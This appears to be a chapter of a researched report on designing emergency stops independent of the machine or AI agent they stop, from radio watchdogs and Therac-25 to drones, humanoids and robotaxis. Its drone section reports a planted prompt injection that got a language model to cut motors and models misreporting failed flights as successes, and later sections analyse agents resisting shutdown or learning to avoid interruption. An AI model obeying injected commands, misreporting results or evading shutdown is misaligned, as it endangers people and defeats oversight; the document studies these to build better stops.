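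Suppose the transmitter sends a message every 50 milliseconds, and the link loses 1 per cent of them at random. If the machine stops after three missed messages in a row, it will stop 150 milliseconds after the link fails, ignoring transit time. The chance of losing any given three messages in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 72,000 messages an hour, a false stop will happen about every 14 hours. Waiting for six missed messages doubles the delay to 300 milliseconds but cuts the chance to one in a trillion, so false stops would be about 1,600 years apart.

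This trade-off is as good as it looks only if each loss is independent of the last, and radio losses often aren't. A robot that drives behind a steel cabinet may lose every message until it comes out the other side. Suppose the link still loses 1 per cent of its messages overall, but each lost message has an even chance of being followed by another. Losses now come in bursts of two on average, and a burst begins about once every 200 messages. One burst in four lasts at least three messages, and one in 32 lasts at least six.

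| Missed messages before stopping | Delay | Time between false stops, independent losses | Time between false stops, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 ms | About 14 hours | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 300 ms | About 1,600 years | Just over 5 minutes |

At the same average loss rate, the six-message setting can produce anything from negligible false stops to more than ten an hour, depending on how long the gaps last. The designer therefore needs to know the gap lengths as well as the average loss rate.

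Average delays can also mislead. Beuster and colleagues compared networks in an office with other Wi-Fi traffic, recording 10,000 cycles for each configuration. With the safety protocol running, Wi-Fi 6 averaged about 5 milliseconds, but its slowest message took almost 90. The private 5G network averaged 27 to 31 milliseconds, but its slowest message took only about 61. An engineer could therefore set a shorter watchdog time on the 5G network.

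The longest 5G delay recorded in the test was 61 milliseconds, which does not establish an upper limit, although the paper calls the delay bounded. The test's 10,000 cycles would last a little over eight minutes at one cycle every 50 milliseconds, the test sensor's reading rate. A test that short would probably miss a gap that occurs once a day, and the researchers have not yet tested the system under heavy network load.

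An earlier test by the same group, *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), timed the whole path from a wireless emergency stop or light barrier to the resulting action. More than 99 per cent of commands took less than 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5. A watchdog set at 99 milliseconds would therefore have caused a few false stops.

Ding and colleagues left a wider margin when they connected a humanoid robot through wireless PROFIsafe. Messages typically took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog limit was as high as 192 milliseconds. They also kept the robot within range of a single Wi-Fi access point, because switching between access points was the main source of wireless delay. A robot that roams a warehouse would probably need a longer limit.

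### Tests on the Athena rescue robot

Few research teams publish measurements of their robots' remote stops. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) did so in *Athena* for a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot built at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The parts for its remote stop cost about €83.

The handheld sender uses three radio links at once. It transmits 20 times a second over both Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, a short-range protocol for small microcontrollers, and about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range link. These routine messages keep the motors enabled as long as they arrive on at least one link. Pressing the button sends the stop command immediately. If nothing arrives on any link for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts power to its motors. The robot also has buttons on its arm, wired to work even if the microcontroller fails.

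The researchers switched the remote stop 1,000 times in each of five radio conditions:

| Condition | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 metres | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 metres | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 metres | 8 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 metres | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| LoRa only, clear line of sight, 12 metres | 249 ms | 268 ms |

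The pillar left the average delay unchanged but made the longest delay almost four times as long. Even the longest delay is about a tenth of the 2.72 seconds that drivers took on average to take over from an automated car. Speeding up the radio would therefore save little time compared with helping the operator notice the danger sooner.

The figures show how long the robot took to restore power after the sender released the stop, not how long it took to cut power. The team timed the release because voltage falls gradually after a cut, and because the 300-millisecond limit could have triggered a stop by itself and distorted the result. The stop and release commands should take equally long to transmit, so the figures are a reasonable measure of the radio link's delay, but not of the time a complete stop takes.

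A thousand successful attempts can't rule out rare failures. If none of 1,000 attempts takes longer than 300 milliseconds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

The 300-millisecond limit isn't a latency bound either, because the countdown begins when the last message arrives, not when it is sent. On LoRa alone, if routine messages are as slow as those in the test, the robot could keep its motors powered for about 550 milliseconds after the last transmission. LoRa is also a weak back-up against false stops, because at nine messages a second, two consecutive losses exceed the limit. With 1 per cent random loss, this would happen about every 19 minutes. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW both use the crowded 2.4 GHz band, so the same interference could disable both and leave the robot dependent on LoRa.

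### Out of range, out of reach or paired with the wrong machine

Athena's remote works at more than 70 metres in the open but only about 20 metres with obstacles in the way. If the operator walks out of range or the battery goes flat, the messages stop arriving and a watchdog stops the robot. On Alauda's drone, the same faults would have disabled the kill switch without anyone knowing. Even with a watchdog, operators need some warning, if only to avoid an unnecessary stop. FME (2024), a Dutch association of technology companies, advises that wireless controls monitor the connection and show its state unambiguously.

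A watchdog can't help someone who sees the danger but has no remote. For this reason, ISO 13850 requires a machine with a wireless or detachable control station to also have at least one permanently available emergency stop on the machine itself. According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, a manufacturer's guide to the standard, hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor, within direct reach. On a mobile robot, however, a person has to approach the moving machine to press a button on its body. More remotes would help, but only if people bring them. Alauda's safety documents said that every spotter would carry a kill switch, but there was only one on the day.

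A remote can also control the wrong machine. *Safety alert*, from New Zealand's workplace safety regulator WorkSafe, describes an operator in an office who picked up the remote for a continuous miner, a large coal-cutting machine. As he handled the controls, a different continuous miner started in a workshop about 250 metres away, where maintenance testing was under way. Both remotes used the same frequency. Nobody was hurt, and the mine put the two machines on separate frequencies. WorkSafe also advises labelling each remote with the machine it controls.

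Two remotes can also send conflicting commands to one machine. In the United States, the Mine Safety and Health Administration investigated a non-fatal accident with a continuous miner and found a spare remote set to the same frequency as the one in use. Schmidt's *Continuous miner safety alert following incident* reports that the machine could respond to whichever remote had the higher battery voltage. An operator whose remote had a partly drained battery might therefore lose control to a colleague with a freshly charged spare. The manufacturers responded by giving every transmitter a unique code, as PROFIsafe does for each connection. If the receiver detects two active remotes, it can cut power to the machine's pump.

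Hoist Magazine points out that a passer-by who sees an emergency can't tell whether a remote lying on a bench is switched on or which machine it belongs to, and may waste time pressing a button that does nothing. Illuminated buttons are one remedy, and ISO 13850 also lets manufacturers cover inactive buttons or provide storage for unused remotes.

A light that shows whether an emergency stop button is active helps only if it is accurate. IFA, the German institute for occupational safety, treats the light as part of the safety system in *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019). Someone may rely on an inactive button if it lights up, so IFA wants the light monitored to the same standard as the stop itself. On a handheld remote, it accepts slightly weaker monitoring for the opposite fault, an active button that stays dark, because people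 can still use the fixed buttons on the machine.

In a warehouse with ten robots, an emergency stop button on the wall might stop one robot, one aisle or the whole fleet. ISO 13850 requires that people at the button be able to tell which, and that pressing it not prevent anyone from stopping another area. A single button for the whole fleet would spare people from having to find the right one, if stopping all the robots at once doesn't create a new danger.

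## Keeping the stop independent of the agent's software

An emergency stop has to work whatever the agent's software does. If the stop command is only a request to that software, it can fail when the software malfunctions, even if the radio link is perfect. In practice, the stop's independence depends on what it does not share with the agent.

| Shared with the agent | How sharing it can defeat the stop |
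|---|---|
| Processor | A program that hangs or takes all the computing time keeps the stop routine from running |
| Code | One bug in a common library or operating system disables the agent and the stop together |
| Power supply | A voltage dip that makes the agent misbehave also resets the stop circuit |
| Network | Heavy traffic from the agent delays the stop command |
| Sensors | The false reading behind a dangerous action also makes the situation look safe to the stop |
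| Credentials | An agent with an administrator's password can cancel the stop or lock the operator out |
| Right to change settings | An agent that can raise a speed limit or lengthen a watchdog time can remove the protection without touching the button |

Most stops share at least one of the seven with the system they stop, and some sharing is harmless. The lathe's stop circuit and motor can use the same mains supply, because losing that supply also cuts power to the motor. For each shared part, the designer has to check whether its failure would cause a stop or prevent one. Shared credentials and settings hardly matter on a simple lathe, whose controls can't log in anywhere, but an AI agent may hold the same passwords as the engineer who is supposed to stop it.

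Engineers call a single fault that disables both the controlled system and its stop a common-cause failure. Adding a second copy of a part doesn't prevent this if both copies contain the same mistake. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two navigation units with identical hardware and software. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, a number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the back-up unit shut down. The main unit shut down for the same reason within a tenth of a second. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

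### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25 radiotherapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times stronger because a filter absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, and if it was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the concentrated beam. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against such errors. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks, so the same computer both positioned the turntable and checked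 its position.

Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that led to the Therac-25 deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, but that its interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was injured.

The Therac-25's sensors failed along with its software. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed each time the machine paused, until it locked after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The chambers that measured the radiation could not measure the concentrated beam accurately and indicated a low dose, so the operator had no reliable evidence that anything was wrong.

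A consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and in November 1985 the Canadian regulator asked AECL to fit one. AECL did not do so at the time, and four more overdoses followed. In an earlier safety analysis, the company had put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure or counting software errors. In 1987, AECL agreed to add independent hardware, including a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation is too strong.

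Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and that software should never have sole responsibility for safety. Besides the programming, they blamed AECL for failing to investigate early reports and for treating each bug as the last one, although "there will always be another bug". In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson notes that software still often controls the remaining hardware back-ups.

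### Safe torque off

Modern motor drives apply the Therac-25 lesson by using software to control the motor and a separate circuit that can disable it. A drive turns a motor by switching a set of transistors, usually six, in a precise order thousands of times a second. Safe torque off, a function defined in the IEC's drive standard 61800-5-2, blocks the pulses that operate the transistors, typically through two channels. The software can keep issuing commands, but without those pulses the motor can't keep turning under power.

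Transistor failures rarely stop this design from working. A single transistor stuck in the "on" position can't make the motor rotate. Two stuck at once can make a permanent-magnet motor jerk, but only by part of a turn, which is at most 45 degrees in a motor with four pairs of magnetic poles.

Safe torque off is enough only when a motor without torque is harmless. It doesn't brake a spinning load, hold up a raised one or make the wiring safe to touch. It would also make a two-legged robot fall, because the robot's software could no longer keep it balanced. Many drives come with a wire link across the safety terminals so they can run without a stop circuit, and if an installer leaves the link in place, the stop button has no effect.

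Safe stop 1, the function in the lathe, has a timed version that gives the drive's ordinary software a fixed period to slow the spindle. Safe torque off then follows whether or not the spindle has slowed. If the software has crashed, the spindle will coast for longer, but the software can't keep driving it.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A car or an aircraft often can't safely lose power, so its independent stop needs some ability to steer or brake. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a way to do this without trusting the main software, which *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that programmers have proved correct. The fast program may reorder the list but can't add, delete or change anything in it. A simple check then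 tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the result is late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture checks only whether the vehicle could still recover afterwards. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in a form that comes down to two lines:

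- If the predicted next state is in the safe set, apply the complex controller's command.
- Otherwise, apply the back-up controller's command.

The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but an accident can no longer be prevented. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. A car at speed v that can slow at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres, so the monitor has to act before the car gets that close to the wall.

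Aircraft already use this approach, known more generally as run-time assurance. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, as the third call went out, an automatic system that had detected the coming collision with the ground rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller has a simpler back-up based on the control rules of the 747, and Sha explains that the aircraft should always stay within the range that the back-up can handle.

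Such a monitor is a protective stop, but designers can connect an emergency stop button to the same switch. ASTM International's standard F3269 sets out how to use these monitors in aircraft.

For the pattern to work, Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the back-up, and that the back-up always runs in time and works despite every fault the designers have assumed. The first requirement is hard to meet on a shared computer. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out that even a formally verified monitor is exposed to errors in the operating system and processor it runs on. They moved the trusted part into separate hardware, and it kept a balancing pendulum under control when they deliberately caused faults in the controller and the operating system.

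Separate hardware doesn't help if the monitor's predictions are wrong. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model. For example, a monitor that assumes dry-road braking will act too late on ice.

### Flight termination

A flight termination system destroys a rocket or cuts its thrust if the rocket heads towards people. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends a coded radio command. Receivers with their own batteries then shut down the engines or set off charges that break open the tanks. Newer rockets can carry an automatic version, in which a computer separate from the guidance system compares the rocket's position with boundaries that safety staff approved before launch.

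The Ariane 5 failure showed the value of this separation. When the rocket swerved, aerodynamic forces began to tear off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system. That system worked without the navigation units, which had already failed.

Flight termination makes sense only if falling debris will do less harm than continued flight, so launch crews keep people out of the area below. The charges must also be powerful enough to break up the rocket quickly. On the first test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the command system worked independently and the charges fired, but by Elon Musk's account the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, which was far too slow.

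The EU requires a similar system for drones in its C5 class. Both the means of ending a flight and the way the pilot activates it must be independent of the automatic flight control. The rule covers activation because a separate parachute would be useless if the pilot could release it only through an autopilot that had failed. Independence is not enough if the stop doesn't fail safely. Alauda's racing drone had a kill switch with its own radio link, but a fault in the switch left the motors running.

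### A language model in command of a drone

AI agents add a new problem, because the software in charge may take seconds to respond even when nothing is wrong. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, measured this delay in 22 language models that flew drones by calling functions such as "take off". A server checked every command before passing it to the autopilot. The researchers scored 1,037 trials, all but 27 of them in simulation.

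A model's turn, in which it reads the latest results and chooses its next command, took a median of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, with no upper bound. A model needs at least one turn to request an emergency stop and at least two to cut the motors, because the server requires confirmation first. With the slowest model, two median turns take 6.2 seconds, in which a drone at 10 metres per second travels 62 metres. The server's checks added a median of only 0.12 milliseconds, but that is the time to refuse a new command, not to stop a drone that is already moving.

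Ramos Silva and Burke call the stop that runs through the model "the weakest stop in the system". They conclude that a stop with a bounded response time must sit beneath both the model and the server. During the real flights, a safety pilot held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot. The researchers used it in flight on two drones, which shows that it can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail. The switch was independent of the language model but not of the autopilot, so it might not have worked if the autopilot had crashed.

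The experiments also compared safeguards inside and outside the model's control. In one mission, the text the model read included an instruction, planted by the researchers, to cut the motors. The server replied with a warning and a one-time code, which the model had to return to confirm the command. One model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, while the simulated drone was on the ground. The confirmation step failed because it relied on the judgement of the model it was meant to check. The researchers recommend a button that a person presses on a channel the model can't read or write, but they have not built one.

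The geofence, a boundary that the server enforces, worked better. In 110 trials, the researchers told a model to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, well outside the permitted zone. The model declined in 48 trials, and the server rejected the command in the other 62. With an older server that had no geofence, drones left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

The researchers wrote and ran the tests behind these results themselves, and they assumed that the network, server and flight data were sound. Another program with access to the autopilot could bypass the server. The server also falls short of ASTM's pattern, because it mostly rejects commands and seldom takes control to recover the aircraft.

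The operator can't rely on the model to report trouble either. Of the 124 failed flights, the model reported 62 as successes, so a person who watches only its messages may never learn that a stop is needed.

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose a lower-level safeguard in which circuits close to the motors limit thrust and override commands regardless of what the software does. They have published a design but no prototype or measurements.

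### Agents with no motive to resist

Developers and researchers have seen AI agents interfere with shutdown or monitoring. A separate stop limits what such an agent can do. The alternative is to design an agent that has no reason to interfere.

An agent can resist a stop even without a survival instinct, because being switched off would keep it from completing its task, such as fetching coffee. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot that aims to serve a person would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can bypass the switch and act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

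A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, the result is:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

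Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person blocks the bad outcome. The robot therefore gains 6 on average by leaving the switch alone.

The gain shrinks if the robot becomes more confident or the person makes mistakes. The table uses the same two outcomes, with the person equally likely to choose wrongly in either case.

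| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain from waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure would therefore bypass anyone who is wrong more than about one time in 50. This may be right for a driverless car carrying a toddler, an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. But it is dangerous if the robot's confidence is misplaced, because that is when people most need the switch. Making the robot less certain would strengthen its incentive to wait but also make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

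Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the robot's beliefs as a bell curve and assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions usually unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Without that assumption, a robot may avoid being switched off even when the person is perfectly rational.

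A more basic objection is that the robot defers only while it has something to learn from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if it can learn about U in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Critics use the term "fully updated deference" for the end point, where a robot has learned all it can from people and no longer has a reason to obey them. Ryan Carey added in 2018 that a programming error in the robot's model of human preferences could remove its motive to accept a shutdown. This kind of stop therefore still depends on the agent's software being correct.

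In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study a narrower problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and staff then shut the robot down and bring it in. These interrupted trips earn nothing, so going outside earns at most about 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, where it avoids being stopped, though nobody intended to teach it this.

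Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning rates an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower the ratings it gives. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible.

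Their proofs assume that the reward function is correct and that the agent keeps exploring every situation indefinitely. To keep exploring, the agent must sometimes carry on after someone presses the button. The chance that it obeys rises towards 100 per cent but may never reach it. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, an agent that has been in the same situation 10,000 times still ignores one press in 100. A smaller constant reduces the failures but also slows exploration. Machine-safety engineers would not accept an emergency stop designed to ignore some presses.

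Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use these methods to train language models by reinforcement learning, so the proof doesn't cover many of today's agents.

Even an agent that is willing to stop needs a separate stop, because it can't stop itself if its program has frozen. Removing the motive to resist is more useful as a second safeguard, because it makes the agent less likely to look for a weakness in the separate stop.

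### When the separate stop knows too little

A stop that doesn't share the agent's sensors or software usually has less information, so it may act at the wrong moment. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket four minutes after launch because they had lost its tracking data. The rocket was on course, and Rocket Lab traced the data loss to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment. The officials were still right to follow the rule and end the flight, since they couldn't tell whether the rocket had strayed.

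Frequent false stops also weaken the protection. Leveson and Turner report that a therapist at one Therac-25 clinic saw an average of 40 interruptions for low dose rates on some days, and that an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. Run-time monitors can also step in too early because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the usual ways of calculating a safe set in advance can leave out many safe states. Monitors can also miss slower problems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing designs mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its trip.

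However, more information doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the pedestrian more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency, while Volvo's simulations suggest that the car's ordinary braking system would probably have avoided hitting her. An emergency stop also needs less information than an automatic monitor. The person who presses the button has already judged the situation, so the device only has to detect the press and carry out the stop.

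Designers can often use the agent's knowledge without depending on it, as in the lathe's safe stop 1. The agent gets a short, fixed time to stop as well as it can, and then the separate circuit cuts the power whether or not the agent has stopped. This works if cutting the power at that point is acceptable. A car in the fast lane may instead need a back-up that can see, steer and find somewhere to pull over. That back-up needs its own sensors and much more software, which makes it harder to verify and more likely to contain errors.

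## What condition the stop leaves the system in

Cutting the power to a level conveyor belt ends the danger, because friction stops the belt and it then stays still without electricity, sensors or working software. Engineers call this kind of safe state fail-passive, because it lasts even if everything in the machine has failed. Many other machines become dangerous when they lose power.

| Machine | Without power | A safer condition | What that condition needs |
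|---|---|---|---|
| Level conveyor | Stops and stays still | The same | Nothing |
| Hoist holding a load | Can drop the load | Load held by a brake | A brake that works without power |
| Two-legged robot | Falls over | Standing still | Battery, sensors, motors and balancing software |
| Drone with rotors | Falls | A controlled landing, or a descent by parachute | Motors and flight control, or a working parachute |
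| Car in a fast lane | Slows to a halt in traffic with nothing steering it | Parked off the road | Steering, brakes, sensors and driving software |

Electricity holds the hoist's brake open and a spring closes it, so the load stays where it is when the power fails. No equally simple device keeps a two-legged robot on its feet. Standing is an active safe state, which means it lasts only while the power and control software keep working. The robot will fall when its battery runs out unless it sits down or someone props it up first.

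### A humanoid that stops by standing still

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call the mismatch between such robots and the machinery rules the "fail-passive gap". In their August 2026 study, they built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find where those rules fail.

The robot picked up and put down a small cube in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop button, a safety controller sent a stop message by wireless PROFIsafe. The robot could not move again until someone acknowledged the stop.

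The sensors, button and controller were all certified, and engineers can calculate how often such a chain fails. In a conventional Siemens design, the last link is a pair of contactors that cut the power. In the humanoid, the last link is a program on the robot's own computer that receives the stop message and tells the walking software to halt, so the emergency stop depends on the software it is supposed to override. The computer is ordinary commercial hardware, and nobody has established how often the balancing software fails or what it does when it fails.

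That software also needs time. With both feet on the ground, the robot has a wide base and can stop quickly. In mid-step it would topple if it froze, so it must first put the raised foot down where it can absorb the body's momentum. Braking harder may not help, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot too far to recover its balance. Safety distances must therefore allow for a stop in mid-step, and for the robot walking towards people.

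The researchers also tested the loss of the stop signal by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and halting the safety controller, with three trials of each. The robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

These results show that the watchdog works with several kinds of signal loss, but after only twelve trials the true rate of falls could be as high as about 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The balancing software was working throughout, so the trials didn't test what happens when it fails, which is the failure that matters most for an active safe state.

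Ding and colleagues do not claim a certified safety level for the complete robot or a failure rate for the part inside it. They have not yet measured how stopping distance varies with speed, or how often the system stops without cause. They say only that the halt "tentatively" resembles stop category 1. Because the power stays on, the halt as tested looks more like category 2, which ISO 13850 does not allow for an emergency stop. A humanoid's stop might qualify for category 1 if the robot sat or lay down before losing power, though this would take longer and could trap someone underneath.

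Until someone can certify the balancing software, the researchers recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and physically protecting people in case it falls. If everyone stays farther away than the robot can reach when it topples, cutting the power becomes acceptable again, at least for people's safety.

### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on what it is doing at that moment. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this for the same model of robot. They first fixed what the robot would do in an emergency, which was to move to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. The network then estimates a probability for the robot's current state, x:

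V(x) is the chance that the robot reaches this stance within a time limit without falling, hitting anything it shouldn't, or exceeding a joint limit.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at or above a chosen threshold. The researchers generated training examples by recording the robot's movements during a task, replaying individual moments in a simulator and triggering the stop from each. Most moments were easy to stop from and added little to the network's training, so the researchers sampled more densely where its predictions had been wrong. Trained on about 7,300 examples chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9 per cent of the unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3 per cent when trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples.

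On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of unsafe states but raised false alarms on 30 per cent of safe ones. In simulation, a more cautious threshold caught 99.4 per cent of unsafe states but raised false alarms on 38 per cent of safe ones. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the network recognised only 74.7 per cent of unsafe states, because the robot's feet stuck and it tipped over in ways the network had not learned.

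Most of the unsafe states in this task occurred while the robot stood picking up or placing an object, when moving its arms to the emergency position would have made them hit something. The best response to a low score is therefore unclear. A robot that is starting to lose its balance should stop at once, before its chances of stopping safely get worse, but if its hands are inside a machine, stopping at once could cause the collision that the network predicts. Sun and colleagues suggest a separate recovery movement that would first bring the robot back to a state from which it can stop safely, but they haven't built one. They also haven't yet connected the monitor to the system that would trigger the stop.

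Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, the second of the safety integrity levels. This doesn't follow, because their figure is the share of simulated test states that the network classified correctly, while a SIL describes how rarely a whole safety function fails dangerously, including through hardware faults. Ding and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, say that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself support certification.

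### A safety standard still in draft

No published safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the main standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of a robot moving around. The international engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when still.

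ISO is now writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Consultation on the committee draft has begun, so the requirements may still change. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean publication in about mid-2028.

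The standard will apply only to workplaces that the public can't freely enter, and a planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. Neither will cover a humanoid that looks after someone at home.

China is also planning mandatory standards. In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 周 and 张 (2026) write that the industry ministry would invite comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for several humanoid standards, including electrical and mechanical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't yet settle how a humanoid should stop.

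### Stopping a car in traffic

Makers of automated cars call their safe state a minimal risk condition, meaning the stable, stopped condition that a car must reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates the requirement. The engineering association SAE's definition requires a stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not the lowest risk possible. A car stopped in its lane can qualify, as can one parked at the roadside.

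Which of these a car can reach depends on what still works. Designers therefore grade the stops, so that a car with a minor fault can look for a good place and a car that can no longer see simply brakes. The Technical University of Munich's team used three grades in the driverless car that won the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) in 2024. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, describe them:

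- **Safe stop:** the car slows to a halt while still planning its path around other cars.
- **Emergency stop:** the car follows the last safe emergency path it calculated and brakes as hard as it can.
- **Hard emergency:** the car can no longer drive itself safely, so it applies all its brakes and points its wheels straight ahead.

The second grade works because the planning software calculates an emergency path alongside its racing path, so the car already has a route to follow if that software fails. But the route soon goes out of date. The cars reached about 70 metres per second and could brake at roughly 20 metres per second squared, so a full stop takes at least 3.5 seconds and more than 120 metres. Another car could move into the path in that time. The third grade is cruder, since a car with straight wheels will leave the track in a bend. This is easier to accept on an empty racetrack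 with run-off areas than on a street with a pavement.

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, used five grades, according to the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator:

| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless, but needs a repair | Keeps working until the end of the day |
| DS2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
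| DS3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the back-up system and steers out of high-risk places such as junctions |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car attempts less ambitious stops as it loses abilities, which is sensible if it has detected what is wrong. But a car with fully working equipment can still misinterpret its surroundings, and it will then choose an ambitious stop when it should stay put.

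### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after the impact.

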